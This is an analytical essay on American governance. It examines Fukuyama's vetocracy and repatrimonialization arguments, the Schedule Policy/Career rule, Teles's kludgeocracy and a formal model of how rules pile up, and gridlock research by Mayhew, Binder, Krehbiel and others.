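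Fukuyama's charge has moved in the same direction. In 2013 he blamed outside groups working through Congress, but the charge is now against the president, and much of the case concerns the career civil service. In *End of History Doesn’t Mean Civil Rights Gains Can’t Be Lost*, Dalmia (2026) introduced her interview with him under the statement that Trump "is repatrimonializing the state". *Sins of the Father*, by Hanson and Kopstein, two scholars of patrimonial rule, applied the term to the administration. When the magazine Persuasion published the piece, it pointed readers to a post by Fukuyama on the same subject.

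### The case for Schedule Policy/Career

On his first day back in office, Trump ordered a new category of federal job called Schedule Policy/Career, for career officials whose work influences policy. It revived Schedule F, a 2020 order that President Biden had reversed. The final rule, issued in February 2026, could cover 50,000 people, about 2 percent of the federal workforce (Luhby 2026, *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers*). In June the administration moved the first 8,000 or so into the new category, nearly all of them senior. An agency can now dismiss these officials without notice or a chance to respond, and they cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the independent body that hears such cases (Rock-Torcivia 2026, *How the return of the spoils system could reshape U.S. federal science*).

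The administration argues in the Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) that the whole nation elects the president, but he must rely on thousands of career officials to carry out the law. If he can't remove those who resist, the argument goes, voters can't change what the government does. Scott Kupor, the office's director, said that some employees "resist or slow-walk" presidential policy because they expect no consequences, though FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* notes that he offered no evidence that officials pursue policies of their own. The administration's argument is about vetocracy because it treats civil servants as holding a practical veto over an elected government.

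The office also argues from history. Patronage works through hiring, since a politician gains little by firing an official if he can't give the job to a supporter. The reformers of 1883 therefore regulated hiring and left agencies largely free to dismiss people. Federal employees couldn't appeal a dismissal outside their agency until veterans gained that right in the 1940s. The officials who ran the New Deal programs that Fukuyama admires had much weaker job protection than their successors, so a competent state evidently doesn't need today's appeal rights.

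But the same history counts against part of the rule. From 1912 the law required a reason for dismissal, written notice and a chance to reply, and officials in the new category lose all three. The office answers that political discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers remain illegal and that agencies will fill the jobs through the usual merit procedures. But the rule moves enforcement of those bans from the independent Office of Special Counsel to the agencies themselves. *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), a lawyer's commentary in the National Law Review, objects that an agency's own general counsel, who may owe the job to the president, could end up judging the complaints.

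Not all supporters describe the hiring rules the same way. Bannan (2026), defending the change for the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity in *OPM’s Final “Schedule Policy/Career” Rule is Published*, describes the positions as filled by presidential administrations "instead of through the civil service system". If that proves true in practice, the historical defense fails, because politicians could give the vacant jobs to their own supporters. The best test of repatrimonialization is who gets dismissed and who replaces them, but officials reclassified in June 2026 have not been in the category long enough for that test.

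### Too many vetoes or too few?

Fukuyama rejects the administration's diagnosis. In a panel published by The UnPopulist (2026), he said that American bureaucrats are "over-controlled", as he had argued in 2013. By that reasoning, dismissal at will makes things worse, because officials who already answer to courts and congressional committees must now also fear the White House. Jonathan Rauch goes further, arguing in an essay quoted in AlterNet's *Analysis details the 100-year-old sociological term that defines Trump’s leadership style* that patrimonial rule eventually cripples a state by removing its procedures.

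Vetoes may still have contributed indirectly, if frustration with slow government helped elect Trump, who promised to break through it. The more direct cause was that Congress did not stop him when he created the new category without a new statute. On the same panel, the journalist Adam Serwer said that Congress was willingly giving its power to the president. Tsebelis's theory predicts something close to this when one disciplined party holds the presidency and both houses.

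Some of the changes failed where someone independent could still refuse them. During the 2025 government shutdown, the administration sent layoff notices to about 4,200 employees. A judge blocked the layoffs and those already dismissed got their jobs back, according to *'Working People Won'*, a report on the later settlement by the progressive outlet Common Dreams. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026) describes a second case. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's parent department had directed it to plan for halving its staff, over the objections of the agency's own supervisors. A judge found this unlawful because rules adopted after Hurricane Katrina leave staffing levels to the agency. Fukuyama's first premise was that courts take over agencies' work, but here a court protected an agency's right to make its own decisions.

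The ruling came late, though, in September 2026, after the administration had already dropped the 50 percent cut. According to Business Standard's *US judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% Fema staffing cuts*, more than 4,300 employees, about 17 percent of the agency's workforce, had left in the 2025 budget year. The agency hired about 2,900 people, but government auditors found that it had lost experience and institutional knowledge, which are harder to restore through a lawsuit than jobs are.

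If the recent decay came from a lack of vetoes, Fukuyama's original theory needs a second mechanism. Many vetoes help organized groups defend old favors, a pattern Baumgartner and his colleagues found, while concentrating discretion in a few hands helps people with connections get new ones. Removing vetoes could therefore replace the first problem with the second, unless impersonal rules also bind whoever gains the power to decide.

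The two problems can also reinforce each other. The checks that failed to stop the president from changing the civil service now make it hard for anyone else to reverse the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at most 56 Senate seats by the count Fukuyama gave Dalmia. Even if they found the extra votes to end debate and passed a law restoring the old job protections, Trump could veto it.

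## Why would many vetoes produce complicated policy instead of no policy?

The political scientist Steven Teles argued in *Kludgeocracy* (2012) that vetoes often fail to stop a law but make it more expensive and much harder to understand. Veto player theory implies that a country whose veto players stand far apart should mostly keep the laws it has, but in 2010 Congress passed the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, which are among the most complicated laws it has ever written.

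Programmers use "kludge" for a clumsy patch that keeps an old system running. Each patch may work well enough, but a program with hundreds of them is hard to follow and tends to crash. Teles thinks American public policy has accumulated patches in the same way, and he calls the result kludgeocracy. He developed the argument further in the journal National Affairs in 2013.

### Veto points as toll booths

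Teles compares a veto point to a toll booth because someone who can stop a bill can ask for something in return for letting it pass. Suppose a senator proposes to replace four job-training programs with one better program, and each old program has a defender on a committee that handles the bill. The defenders don't object to the new program, so each agrees to support the bill if the program they defend is kept. The bill passes, and the country now has five job-training programs, each with its own forms.

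Vetoes produce kludges most directly when the people who hold them demand that a new law leave existing programs alone. Other demands, such as a bridge for a member's district, do less damage because they cost money but can leave the rest of the law unchanged. Teles cites John Ellwood and Eric Patashnik's argument for such "pork" and grants that it may be a reasonable price for getting laws through Congress.

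Tsebelis's model allows for trades between issues, and a toll is one such trade. A sponsor who needs more people's consent has to make more trades.

Many more people can demand concessions than the three veto players Tsebelis counts. In the RealClearPolicy interview *Steven Teles Explains “Kludgeocracy”* (2012), Teles uses the filibuster as his example. A bill needs 51 votes to pass but 60 to end debate, so its sponsors have to find nine more senators, usually in the other party. Teles says this could simply lead to fewer laws, but the extra senators generally ask for a special deal or a weaker version of the policy instead.

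The deal he mentions is the "Cornhusker kickback", a promise of extra Medicaid money for Nebraska that helped win its senator's vote for the Affordable Care Act. Congress took the promise back three months later in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority. Public anger was a major reason, but the reversal also fits Teles's account, since the leaders no longer needed the sixtieth vote.

Committees can also demand changes to a bill before letting it pass. House and Senate leaders often send a large bill to several committees, and five handled the health care bill. Each committee may rewrite the bill on different principles, and the leaders must then combine the versions. Teles believes the law would have been simpler if one committee in each chamber had written it. Sponsors also learn to pack many proposals into one enormous bill, because getting one bill past every veto point is easier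 than getting ten past them.

Good Authority's *american policy making is a succession of kludges* connects Teles's argument with that of another political scientist, Terry Moe, who argues that opponents of American laws help design them. Farhang's account of Title VII fits Moe's argument, since the ban on job discrimination came with a roundabout way of enforcing it.

A veto point works like a toll booth only if the person who controls it wants something the bill's sponsors can give. Sponsors can win over a senator who wants to protect a local hospital, but they may have nothing to offer one who thinks the whole law is wrong. Teles doesn't count how often veto points stop bills and how often they only complicate them, and Baumgartner's study of lobbying showed that outright failure is common too. So the toll-booth argument is best read as an account of the laws that do pass.

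### Reasons to hide the government

Teles also blames public opinion. Americans tend to favor small government in principle while wanting the government to do more about pensions, health care, poverty and pollution. Politicians can satisfy both wishes by helping people in ways that don't look like government. A tax deduction costs the Treasury as much as a check for the amount the taxpayer saves, but it looks like a tax cut. In the interview, Teles said that Congress could never have created a spending program that distributed money the way the mortgage interest deduction does. A household in the 32 percent tax bracket saves $3,200 by deducting $10,000 of interest, one in the 12 percent bracket saves $1,200, and one that doesn't itemize saves nothing.

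The political scientist Suzanne Mettler calls this hidden part of the welfare state the "submerged state". As Teles summarizes her research, people who use 529 plans, which are tax-favored accounts for education, or who get the tax break on health insurance from an employer don't experience these benefits as government programs. They can therefore believe that they manage on their own and that only others live off the government. They are also unlikely to notice who gains most from these programs, which suits organized groups that want to keep their benefits out of public debate.

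Federalism makes policy more complicated still. Southern politicians, and to a lesser extent the political machines of the big cities, had enough power in Congress to insist that states and cities run many of the early social programs. Congress and the courts later imposed thousands of federal rules on those programs without taking them over. The two levels of government now share responsibility for most domestic policy, and neither is clearly to blame when something goes wrong. Teles cites the political scientist Martha Derthick's work on the New Orleans levees, which failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Confusion about who was in charge of the levees contributed to the disaster.

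Some of the complexity was deliberate. Conservatives who couldn't stop federal spending on schools in the 1960s insisted on many small grants, expecting these to grow less than a single large one. They were wrong, because each grant acquired its own defenders. In the George W. Bush years, Republicans accepted a prescription drug benefit for the elderly on condition that private insurers ran it. Teles says they hoped the elderly would credit the insurers rather than the government.

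The last cause Teles gives is an industry that benefits from complexity. Limits on the number of federal employees push agencies to hire contractors and consultants, who learn how the programs work and become hard to do without. They also have the money and the motive to lobby against simplification. Teles includes think tanks in this industry because their analysts get more attention for proposing a clever new savings incentive than for repeating the case for a simple public pension.

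These causes make it harder to say how much vetoes are to blame. In a 2013 Irish Times column, *If US society believes government is always bad*, the economist Paul Krugman put most of the blame on ideology. The United States already had a simple system, Medicare, in which the government pays most medical bills for people aged 65 and over. Krugman argued that hostility to government kept Congress from extending it to everyone and also lay behind proposals to make Medicare more complicated. But he also mentioned the power of the insurance industry and the reluctance of workers with good insurance to give it up. Both would have been obstacles even in a parliament with a single veto player.

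In *Steven Teles on “Kludgeocracy” and the Role of Government in Society*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a critic blames complicated policy on the range of things that government does. The critic argues that a state that regulates nearly everything will be complicated however it makes its laws, and sees little evidence that highly centralized France has less of a problem. The critic distinguishes range from size, because a government could spend a great deal on a few simple tasks. Social Security, which Teles admires, is very large but fairly simple.

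Teles asserts that America has chosen more indirect and incoherent policies than any comparable country, but neither he nor his critic measures complexity abroad. Britain has a single veto player and a notoriously long tax code, so policy can evidently become complicated without many vetoes, though they may still make it worse.

### A model of how rules pile up

The economists Keiichi Kawai, Ruitian Lang and Hongyi Li (2018), in *Political Kludges*, worked out a way for complexity to grow even if nobody collects a toll. Two parties take turns in power and change the same policy. Some of its rules push in one direction, say toward more generous benefits, and the rest push toward stricter ones. If p+ is the number of generous rules and p− the number of strict ones, then:

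- the policy's position is p+ − p−
- its complexity is p+ + p−

Each party has a favorite position and also dislikes complexity. A party's loss is the policy's distance from that position, multiplied by a number called the party's zeal, plus the policy's complexity. A party with a zeal of 4 would accept up to four extra rules to move the policy one step closer to its favorite position.

A party can easily add rules, but it can delete them only in proportion to the existing mix, because removing one rule means removing others that rely on it. Kawai and colleagues give the example of the Alternative Minimum Tax, a second way of calculating income tax that many people consider a poor solution to the problems it was meant to fix. Congress would find it hard to repeal because many other parts of the tax system now rely on it.

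Suppose a policy starts with six generous rules and four strict ones, and that both parties have a zeal of 4. The party in power wants a position of 5, and its rival wants −5.

| Stage | Generous rules | Strict rules | Position | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| The first party adds three generous rules | 9 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| The rival takes over and adds ten strict rules | 9 | 14 | −5 | 23 |
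| The same result after a clean rewrite | 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 |

If the first party had deleted five rules instead, it would have moved the policy farther from 5. The deletion would have removed three generous rules and two strict ones, leaving three generous and two strict, a position of 1.

The rival faces a closer choice. It dislikes most of the rules it inherits, so deleting rules moves the policy its way, but only by 5/13 of a step per rule. Adding a strict rule moves the policy a whole step. Adding the rule is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to the rival, because it gains a step but has to bear one more rule. Deleting one is worth 4 × 5/13 + 1, or about 2.5. So the rival adds rules, as it would at any zeal above 3.25. A less zealous rival would start by deleting rules, and the policy would become simpler.

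The example assumes that each party loses power as soon as it reaches its goal. If the first party had stayed in office after reaching 5, it would have started to simplify the policy by deleting rules of both kinds and adding back enough generous ones to stay at 5. Complexity therefore grows while parties fight over a policy and shrinks while the party in power is satisfied with it.

If the two parties are equally strong, complexity can grow without limit when their goals are further apart than the amount of policy they can change in an average spell in power. In the example, the goals are 10 apart. If parties hold power for four years on average and can change two rules a year, they usually make only eight changes and lose office before they are satisfied. If they can change three rules a year, they make twelve, and the policy eventually becomes simple.

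Both parties must also have a zeal above 2, and the policy must start out fairly complex. A simple policy stays simple because neither party wants to spoil it with rules of the opposite kind. Even when all the conditions hold, runaway complexity isn't certain, because the parties could still clear the rules away if they happened to have a series of long spells in power. Runaway complexity is impossible if one party's spells in power last at least three times as long as the other's.

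In the model, vetoes cause delay. A filibuster or an extra committee reduces the number of rules a party can change each year, for example from twelve to eight. Teles describes a different cause of complexity, in which a party has to grant exemptions to get its law passed. Both could operate at once.

A country might also put up with some complexity because, in the model, reforms that help a party reach its goal and then simplify policy also keep it at one party's favorite position for longer.

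| If this increases | Long-run complexity | Typical distance of policy from the middle |
|---|---|---|
| How often power changes hands | rises | falls |
| Delay in lawmaking | rises | falls |
| One party's dominance over the other | falls | rises |
| Distance between the parties' goals | rises | rises |
| The parties' zeal | rises | stays the same |

A designer who cared only about keeping policy simple would want one dominant party that faces few obstacles. Kawai and colleagues accept that this amounts, crudely, to preferring autocracy to democracy. Of the changes in the table, only moving the parties' goals closer together both reduces complexity and moderates policy, and no procedural reform can impose that.

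In the model, parties that think ahead can make policy either more complex or simpler. A party that wants a position of 5 may push the policy to 7 before an election, so that its rival has farther to move it back. Complexity then grows as if the parties' goals were farther apart than they are. But patient parties could also agree on a compromise position and simplify the policy together, resuming the fight if either one cheats.

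Kawai and colleagues suggest that growing polarization may have made policy more complex in recent decades, but they don't test this against data. The model's assumption about deletion is also severe, since Congress can sometimes remove a single rule, as it did in 2017 when it cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero and left most of the Affordable Care Act in place. In a version of the model where parties can aim their deletions better, complexity can still grow without limit, but it is less likely to.

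Harstad and Loeper offer a third explanation. They ask why governments so often control pollution with quotas and technical standards when a tax would control it more cheaply. In their model, veto players agree more readily to an inefficient policy because it will be easier to repeal later. Kawai and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that bad policy is hard to undo. Both models can be right, because a quota may be wasteful without being entangled with many other rules. But they imply opposite answers about whether making laws easier to repeal would help.

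### What the complexity costs

Most of the burdens Teles describes never appear in a government budget. Social Security deducts contributions from every paycheck and later pays a pension, with little effort from the worker. Someone who saves through tax-favored accounts has to choose among them, pick investments and pay fees. A fee of 1 percent a year reduces savings at retirement by around 20 percent. Schools also lose time, because administrators who answer to dozens of federal grant programs concentrate on following the rules of each.

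His tax figures come from the Taxpayer Advocate, an office inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its 2010 report put the cost of complying with the tax code at $163 billion a year, including 6.1 billion hours of work by individuals and businesses. Brady (2026) added up the IRS's current estimates in *The Hidden Cost of the Tax Code*, written for the foundation of the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group. The total was 6.93 billion hours, worth $320 billion, plus at least $157 billion for software and professional help.

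The newer dollar total is almost three times the older one, but the two aren't comparable. The older one works out at less than $27 an hour even if it covers only time, while Brady values each hour at $46.15 and adds other expenses. The IRS also uses a much lower value than Brady does. In the Federal Register (2025), it estimated that 170 million individual filers spend 1.948 billion hours on their returns, about eleven and a half hours each, at a total cost of $91.8 billion. Brady starts from the same number of hours and gets $139.7 billion.

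The hours are a better guide, though not a good one. They are 14 percent higher than in the 2010 report, while the population has grown by about a tenth. They also change sharply when the IRS revises its methods. The total fell from 7.85 billion in 2019 to 6.08 billion in 2020, largely because the agency corrected an overestimate for businesses. The biggest item today is the form on which brokers report their customers' sales. The IRS expects 4.36 billion of these forms and allows half an hour for each, which seems far too long for a form that a broker's computer fills in. That item makes up nearly a third of the hours, so the official total may be much too high.

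Tax rules have multiplied. The instructions for the main individual tax form were 52 pages long in 1985 and 262 in 2025. Brady counts 9,630 changes to the tax code since 2000, about one a day. One of the latest additions is the Trump Account, a savings account for children. It adds to the accounts that Teles complained about, and the IRS expects families to spend 65 million hours signing up for it.

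But a well-designed layer of new rules can save people work even when the old rules remain. The 2017 tax law kept most of the old deductions but nearly doubled the standard deduction, a fixed amount that taxpayers can subtract without listing their expenses. This gave people a reason to ignore the old deductions. Brady estimates that the change made filing simpler for about 30 million people, and more than 90 percent of taxpayers now take the standard deduction.

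Part of the cost would remain under any tax system, since people with several sources of income will always have some calculations to do. Teles gives a better idea of the avoidable part by citing the 2010 Bowles-Simpson commission on reducing the federal deficit. It found that if Congress abolished all deductions and credits except two that mainly help working families, it could cut tax rates by half for middle-income people and by about a third for top earners without losing revenue. Most of the deductions survive because they have defenders, which fits the toll-booth argument. But Congress also created many of them because a tax break attracts less opposition than spending, and that would be true even with fewer vetoes.

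Medicaid work requirements are a more recent example of a complicated rule added to an old program. Medicaid provides health insurance to people on low incomes, and states run it with federal money. In 2018 Arkansas began to require some adults to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month and to report their hours, at first only through a website. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the requirement the next year. Most people subject to the rule already worked enough or qualified for an exemption, so many of those who lost coverage probably lost it because they didn't complete the reporting. Researchers at Harvard found no increase in employment.

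Georgia used the same 80-hour condition in 2023 to offer Medicaid to poor adults it had not covered before. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in 2025 that the program had spent about twice as much on administration as on medical care. Setting up a new computer system accounts for some of the administrative spending, whose share of the total should fall as more people enroll.

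In 2025 Congress extended the idea to most states. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act requires adults who gained Medicaid through the Affordable Care Act to meet an 80-hour condition, starting no later than January 2027. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected the requirement to leave about five million more people without insurance by 2034.

Republicans passed this law without Democratic votes, under budget rules that prevent a filibuster, so concessions to the opposition can't explain its complexity. The complicated condition also saved the government money, since people who don't complete the paperwork lose their coverage. Teles mostly describes complexity as something politicians accept to get a law passed. Here complexity helped achieve what the law's supporters wanted, and removing veto points would not have prevented it.

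### Compromise and repair

Defenders of kludges can reply that a clumsy law is often much better than no law. Teles agrees in the case of the Affordable Care Act, which he supported despite its faults because he wanted more people to have insurance and saw no other plausible way to achieve that. He said voting against it would not have brought about a government-run system. Krugman called the law "an immense kludge" but predicted in the same column that it would vastly improve the lives of tens of millions of people.

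The same defense applies to Georgia's program. For a poor adult who can meet its condition, the program is better than the previous policy of no coverage. It is worse than the simpler expansion most other states adopted, but that comparison is fair only if Georgia's leaders would have agreed to such an expansion.

Some complexity also comes from treating people fairly. Teles distinguishes avoidable kludges from unavoidable ones, such as deciding who qualifies for disability benefits. A very simple test would give benefits to some people who can work and refuse them to some who can't.

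The defense is convincing for a single vote but weaker for a long series of votes. A legislator who accepts one more exemption to pass a good law makes the next reform slightly harder, and nobody takes that into account at the time. In the model of Kawai and colleagues, complicated policies tend to become more complicated while simple ones stay simple, so clearing away old rules once could bring benefits for decades. Teles accordingly wants to change the conditions that make kludges the only laws that can pass, rather than ask legislators to vote against them.

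He would start by abolishing or sharply limiting the filibuster and by sending each bill to fewer committees. Neither change needs a constitutional amendment. He would also have Congress set the general aims of a law and leave the detailed design to the agency that will run it, much as Fukuyama recommends. For shared programs, he borrows a rule from the legal scholar Michael Greve, "one problem, one government". For instance, the federal government might take over Medicaid completely and leave schools entirely to the states. To weaken the industry that profits from complexity, he would hire more federal employees, pay senior ones better and spend less on consultants.

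Most of these proposals would remove chances for legislators to demand concessions in exchange for letting a bill pass, but the filibuster also slows the party in power. If that party could pass its program quickly, policy would probably be simpler, but it might also swing farther after each election. People and businesses would then have to adapt to a new set of simple rules every few years, an expense Teles doesn't include in his compliance costs.

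Teles thinks most of his institutional reforms have little chance. A more modest proposal is for the Congressional Budget Office to estimate how much time and money people would spend complying with each major bill. The office already estimates a bill's effect on the deficit, and legislators sometimes choose a more complicated design because it makes the deficit look smaller. A compliance estimate would make that choice less attractive. The critic at The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that greater transparency would achieve much, since many voters don't know even basic facts about the federal budget. But the estimate could still influence legislators and journalists, who pay close attention to the deficit estimates.

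Producing a reliable number would be harder. Federal law already requires agencies to estimate the burden of their forms. Brady's foundation checked 392 sets of tax paperwork that the official database listed as having no out-of-pocket cost. Only about a quarter really cost little or nothing. For the rest, the database showed zero even though the IRS had not yet worked out the cost.

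## Has Congress become more gridlocked, and why?

Gridlock means failure to act on issues on the political agenda, and Fukuyama's argument holds only if gridlock has worsened. The number of laws each two-year Congress passes is an unreliable measure of gridlock because it can rise or fall for unrelated reasons.

### Counting laws

Since the late 1980s, Congress has more often bundled many bills into one law. The political scientist Sarah Binder points out in *The Dysfunctional Congress* (2015) that this makes it hard to compare counts of laws across decades. For example, on December 18, 2025, President Trump signed a 1,259-page defense act and a one-page act that named a post office in Guthrie, Oklahoma. Each counts as one law, though the defense act also contained 40 other bills, according to an analysis by the tracking website GovTrack, published in The Fulcrum as *Congress's productive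 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)* (2025).

Press reports of the number of laws enacted in 2025 ranged from fewer than 40 to 68, the number in the National Archives' official list, *119th Congress*. The lower figure probably leaves out joint resolutions. Trump had signed 61 of the 68 laws by December 19, and 23 of those were joint resolutions, which leaves 38. All but one of the 23 resolutions only canceled an agency rule.

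The 119th Congress, with Republicans in control of the House, Senate and presidency, passed 68 laws in its first session. That was twice the 34 passed in the first session of the previous Congress, when Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate and the presidency. But the previous Congress passed 240 more in its second session, according to the National Archives' *118th Congress*, and ended with 274. The 119th had passed about half as many, 149, by November 23, 2026, with a few weeks left, according to the National Archives' *Public Laws*. Whether unified government looks more productive than divided government therefore depends on whether the comparison covers one session or nearly two.

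Counting pages doesn't solve the problem. GovTrack answered complaints about an unproductive 2025 by pointing to 1,976 pages of new law, which matches the official page counts up to December 19. Four-fifths of those pages come from two laws, the defense act and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that introduced the new Medicaid work requirements. GovTrack also notes that five of the last seven presidencies had produced more pages by the same point, and that the cuts to foreign aid, which may have enormous consequences, take up two pages.

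### Important laws and unresolved issues

David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) improved on simple counts by looking only at important laws. Different parties had shared control of Congress and the presidency only 14 percent of the time between 1897 and 1954, but two-thirds of the time between 1955 and 1990. Many political scientists expected this divided government to produce stalemate. Mayhew listed the major laws passed from 1946 to 1990, combining those that observers considered important at the time with those that policy specialists later judged important. He found that Congress passed about as many major laws under divided government as under unified government.

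Mayhew thought other influences mattered more, including the public's appetite for government action, the stage of a president's term and coalitions that cut across left and right. His finding weakens the simplest account of gridlock, that Congress passes little when two parties share power. But the result depended on which laws researchers counted. Sean Kelly reran the analysis in 1993 with different criteria for importance and found that divided government reduced the number of important laws. George Edwards and two colleagues found in 1997 that divided government made bills more likely to fail if the president opposed them, but not if he supported them.

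Binder measures gridlock in each Congress as the share of salient issues on which Congress and the president had not acted by the time that Congress ended. She uses a share because a list of successes can't distinguish a Congress that had little to do from one that ignored most of what it faced. As she explains in *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), she collected the legislative issues discussed in unsigned New York Times editorials and called an issue salient if the paper ran four or more editorials on it during one Congress. She then checked news reports and congressional documents to see whether Congress and the president had acted on it.

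Binder measures gridlock as the share of salient issues that Congress leaves unsettled, while Mayhew counts the important laws it passes. A Congress that settles 12 of 20 issues is 40 percent gridlocked by Binder's measure, and one that settles 14 of 48 is 71 percent gridlocked. The second Congress still ranks higher by Mayhew's count because it passed more important laws.

By Binder's measure, gridlock rose between 1947 and 2012. The Congress that passed much of Lyndon Johnson's Great Society program in the mid-1960s was the most productive. The Congresses of 1999–2000 and 2011–12 tied for the least productive, and the latter left 71 percent of salient issues unresolved. The 2009–10 Congress, which passed the Affordable Care Act and Dodd-Frank, had a gridlock score nearly 30 points lower, but still left immigration, global warming, education and gun control unsettled.

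The ratio depends on one newspaper's view of what Congress should deal with. A conservative who thinks the country needs no new gun laws would see inaction on guns as a success, but the measure counts it as a failure. Unresolved issues also tend to return, so a failure in one Congress can raise the ratio for the next. The number of salient issues jumped after 2000, though Binder found that the Times had not begun to print more editorials.

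Another weakness makes the recent scores too low. Binder counted highway funding as settled when Congress passed a bill in 2012, even though the bill lasted two years instead of the usual six and left open how to pay for roads afterward. So the upward trend is probably real, but the precise numbers are less reliable. The series stops in 2012, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

### The gridlock interval

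Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains how a majority can want a change and still fail to get it. Krehbiel places individual legislators on a line, much as Tsebelis does with veto players, and asks whose vote a bill needs to pass.

Suppose 100 senators stand at positions 1 to 100, from left to right, with a president on the far left. The president will sign a bill that moves policy to the left, but ending debate takes 60 votes, so its supporters have to win over senators 1 through 60. The president will veto a bill that moves policy to the right, and an override takes 67 votes, so its supporters have to win over senators 34 through 100. Policies between 34 and 60 are stuck, and Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval. For example, if the present policy is at 50, a bill to move it to 46 attracts only the 47 senators who are closer to 46 than to 50, and a bill to move it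 to 54 attracts only 48.

If 50 senators are instead at position 20 and the other 50 at 80, the 34th senator from the left is at 20 and the 60th is at 80. The same rules then block changes to any existing policy from 20 to 80. The range has grown from 26 points to 60 with no new veto. This is the clearest explanation of how checks more than two centuries old could have become more obstructive in the past fifty years.

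The model also shows when the filibuster matters. The second row of the table resembles the Senate of 2025, and the third resembles the Senate that will meet in January 2027.

| Senators | President | Stuck when ending debate takes 60 votes | Stuck if a simple majority were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at each position from 1 to 100 | far left | 34 to 60 | 34 to 51 |
| 47 at 20 and 53 at 80 | at 80 | 20 to 80 | only 80 |
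| 56 at 20 and 44 at 80 | at 80 | 20 to 80 | 20 to 80 |

When senators are spread evenly, the filibuster extends the blocked range by only nine positions. Binder explains that a majority can then satisfy the sixtieth senator with a small amendment. When the parties are far apart and the president's party controls Congress with fewer than 60 Senate seats, the filibuster accounts for almost all gridlock. Under divided government it may account for none, because the president would veto the majority's bills anyway.

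In Krehbiel's theory, gridlock breaks when an election replaces the senators whose votes decide the outcome or when events make the existing policy unacceptable to nearly everyone. For example, eight of the 35 salient issues before the Congress of 2001–02 arose from the September 11 attacks, and it acted on all eight. Its overall gridlock score was 34 percent, but it failed to act on almost half of the remaining issues. A crisis does not always break gridlock. After a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in 2012, Congress could not agree on gun laws.

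The model assumes that positions on every issue can be placed along a single line and that legislators vote for whichever policy they prefer. Parties have no role of their own in it, although House leaders can keep a bill from a vote even when most members would pass it, as they did for a time during the 2013 shutdown.

### Divided government or polarization?

Polarization and divided government have both been common since the 1980s, so it is hard to separate their effects using a simple history of Congress. Jones (2001), in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*, separated them by studying individual proposals. He examined the 230 major proposals that Congressional Quarterly listed between 1975 and 1998 and that received recorded final votes in both chambers. Congress enacted 181, and 49 failed.

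Jones measured each proposal's polarization as the gap between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who voted for it. Considered alone, divided government raised a proposal's chance of failure by 12 percentage points. It had no significant effect once Jones controlled for polarization and the share of Senate seats held by the president's party.

The number of Senate seats matters because a party close to 60 needs few votes from its opponents. With no polarization, a proposal had about a 4 percent chance of failing, however many seats the president's party held. When that party held 41 percent of the Senate, failure became more likely than success once polarization passed 48. With 51 percent of the seats, this happened once polarization passed 71, and with 61 percent it never happened. Divided government looked harmful in the simpler comparison because a president whose party doesn't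 control Congress usually has few senators to rely on.

Jones had to leave out about a third of the proposals on the lists because they never reached a recorded vote in both chambers. These include bills that died in committee or that leaders kept off the floor, and many of Washington's veto points are at these stages. Their omission helps explain why only a fifth of his proposals failed, while Binder's scores are far higher. Jones made rough estimates of polarization for most of the missing proposals and found that including them would not have changed his results significantly.

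Binder reached a similar conclusion from the Congresses of 1947 to 2012. Gridlock rose with polarization and with disagreement between the House and Senate. Divided government was also associated with more gridlock, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance, largely because of the 2003–04 Congress. Republicans then held the presidency and both chambers, yet 60 percent of salient issues went unresolved, against an average of 40 percent under unified control. Without that Congress, the effect of divided government is significant. Because the result depends on one observation out of 33, it doesn't justify dismissing divided government as a cause.

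Conflict between the House and Senate gets less attention than conflict between Congress and the president, but it may matter at least as much, as Binder first suggested in *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96* (1999). She measures it by comparing how much support the same compromise text received in each chamber. Congress produced about a hundred such texts per term before 2001 and only about twenty afterward, because party leaders now negotiate many agreements themselves. The measure therefore probably understates how far apart the chambers have been in recent years.

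Binder also tested whether the old patterns still held by fitting her model to the years before 2001 and using it to predict gridlock in the next six Congresses. On average it missed by about one issue per Congress, though it predicted too little gridlock for 2003–04 and 2011–12. This suggests that Congress has become more gridlocked mainly because the familiar causes have grown stronger.

The nature of polarization is less clear, because all these studies infer it from votes. A senator may vote against a bill because he dislikes the policy or because he doesn't want the other party to get credit for it. The political scientist Frances Lee argues that close competition for control of Congress encourages the second motive. Since 1980, House and Senate majorities have been about half as large, on average, as in the preceding half-century, so the minority can usually hope to win control at the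 next election and has less reason to compromise now. If she is right, Krehbiel's diagram explains only part of the gridlock, because legislators block some bills whose policies they would accept.

### Laws with support from both parties

Lee is also a leading skeptic about the effects of polarization. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), she and James Curry examined who voted for the laws Congress has enacted since the 1970s. They found that most laws, including most major ones, still pass with support from both parties. Majority parties today are much more united than those of the 1970s and 1980s, they found, but no better at enacting their programs.

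Congress can be heavily gridlocked even when most of the laws it passes are bipartisan. Suppose it considers 50 bills with support from both parties and 50 with support from only one. If it passes 40 of the bipartisan bills and two of the partisan ones, 95 percent of its new laws will be bipartisan, even though 58 of the 100 bills have failed. The filibuster produces this pattern by letting the minority block most bills that only the majority party supports.

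Curry and Lee's findings are stronger evidence against a different belief, that polarized parties can no longer make laws together at all. Scott Adler and John Wilkerson found similar cooperation in policy areas where laws expire and Congress has to renew them. Committees regularly review the old law, and members of both parties agree on changes. Binder replies that many recent renewals have lasted only a short time, which may have been necessary to pass them at all.

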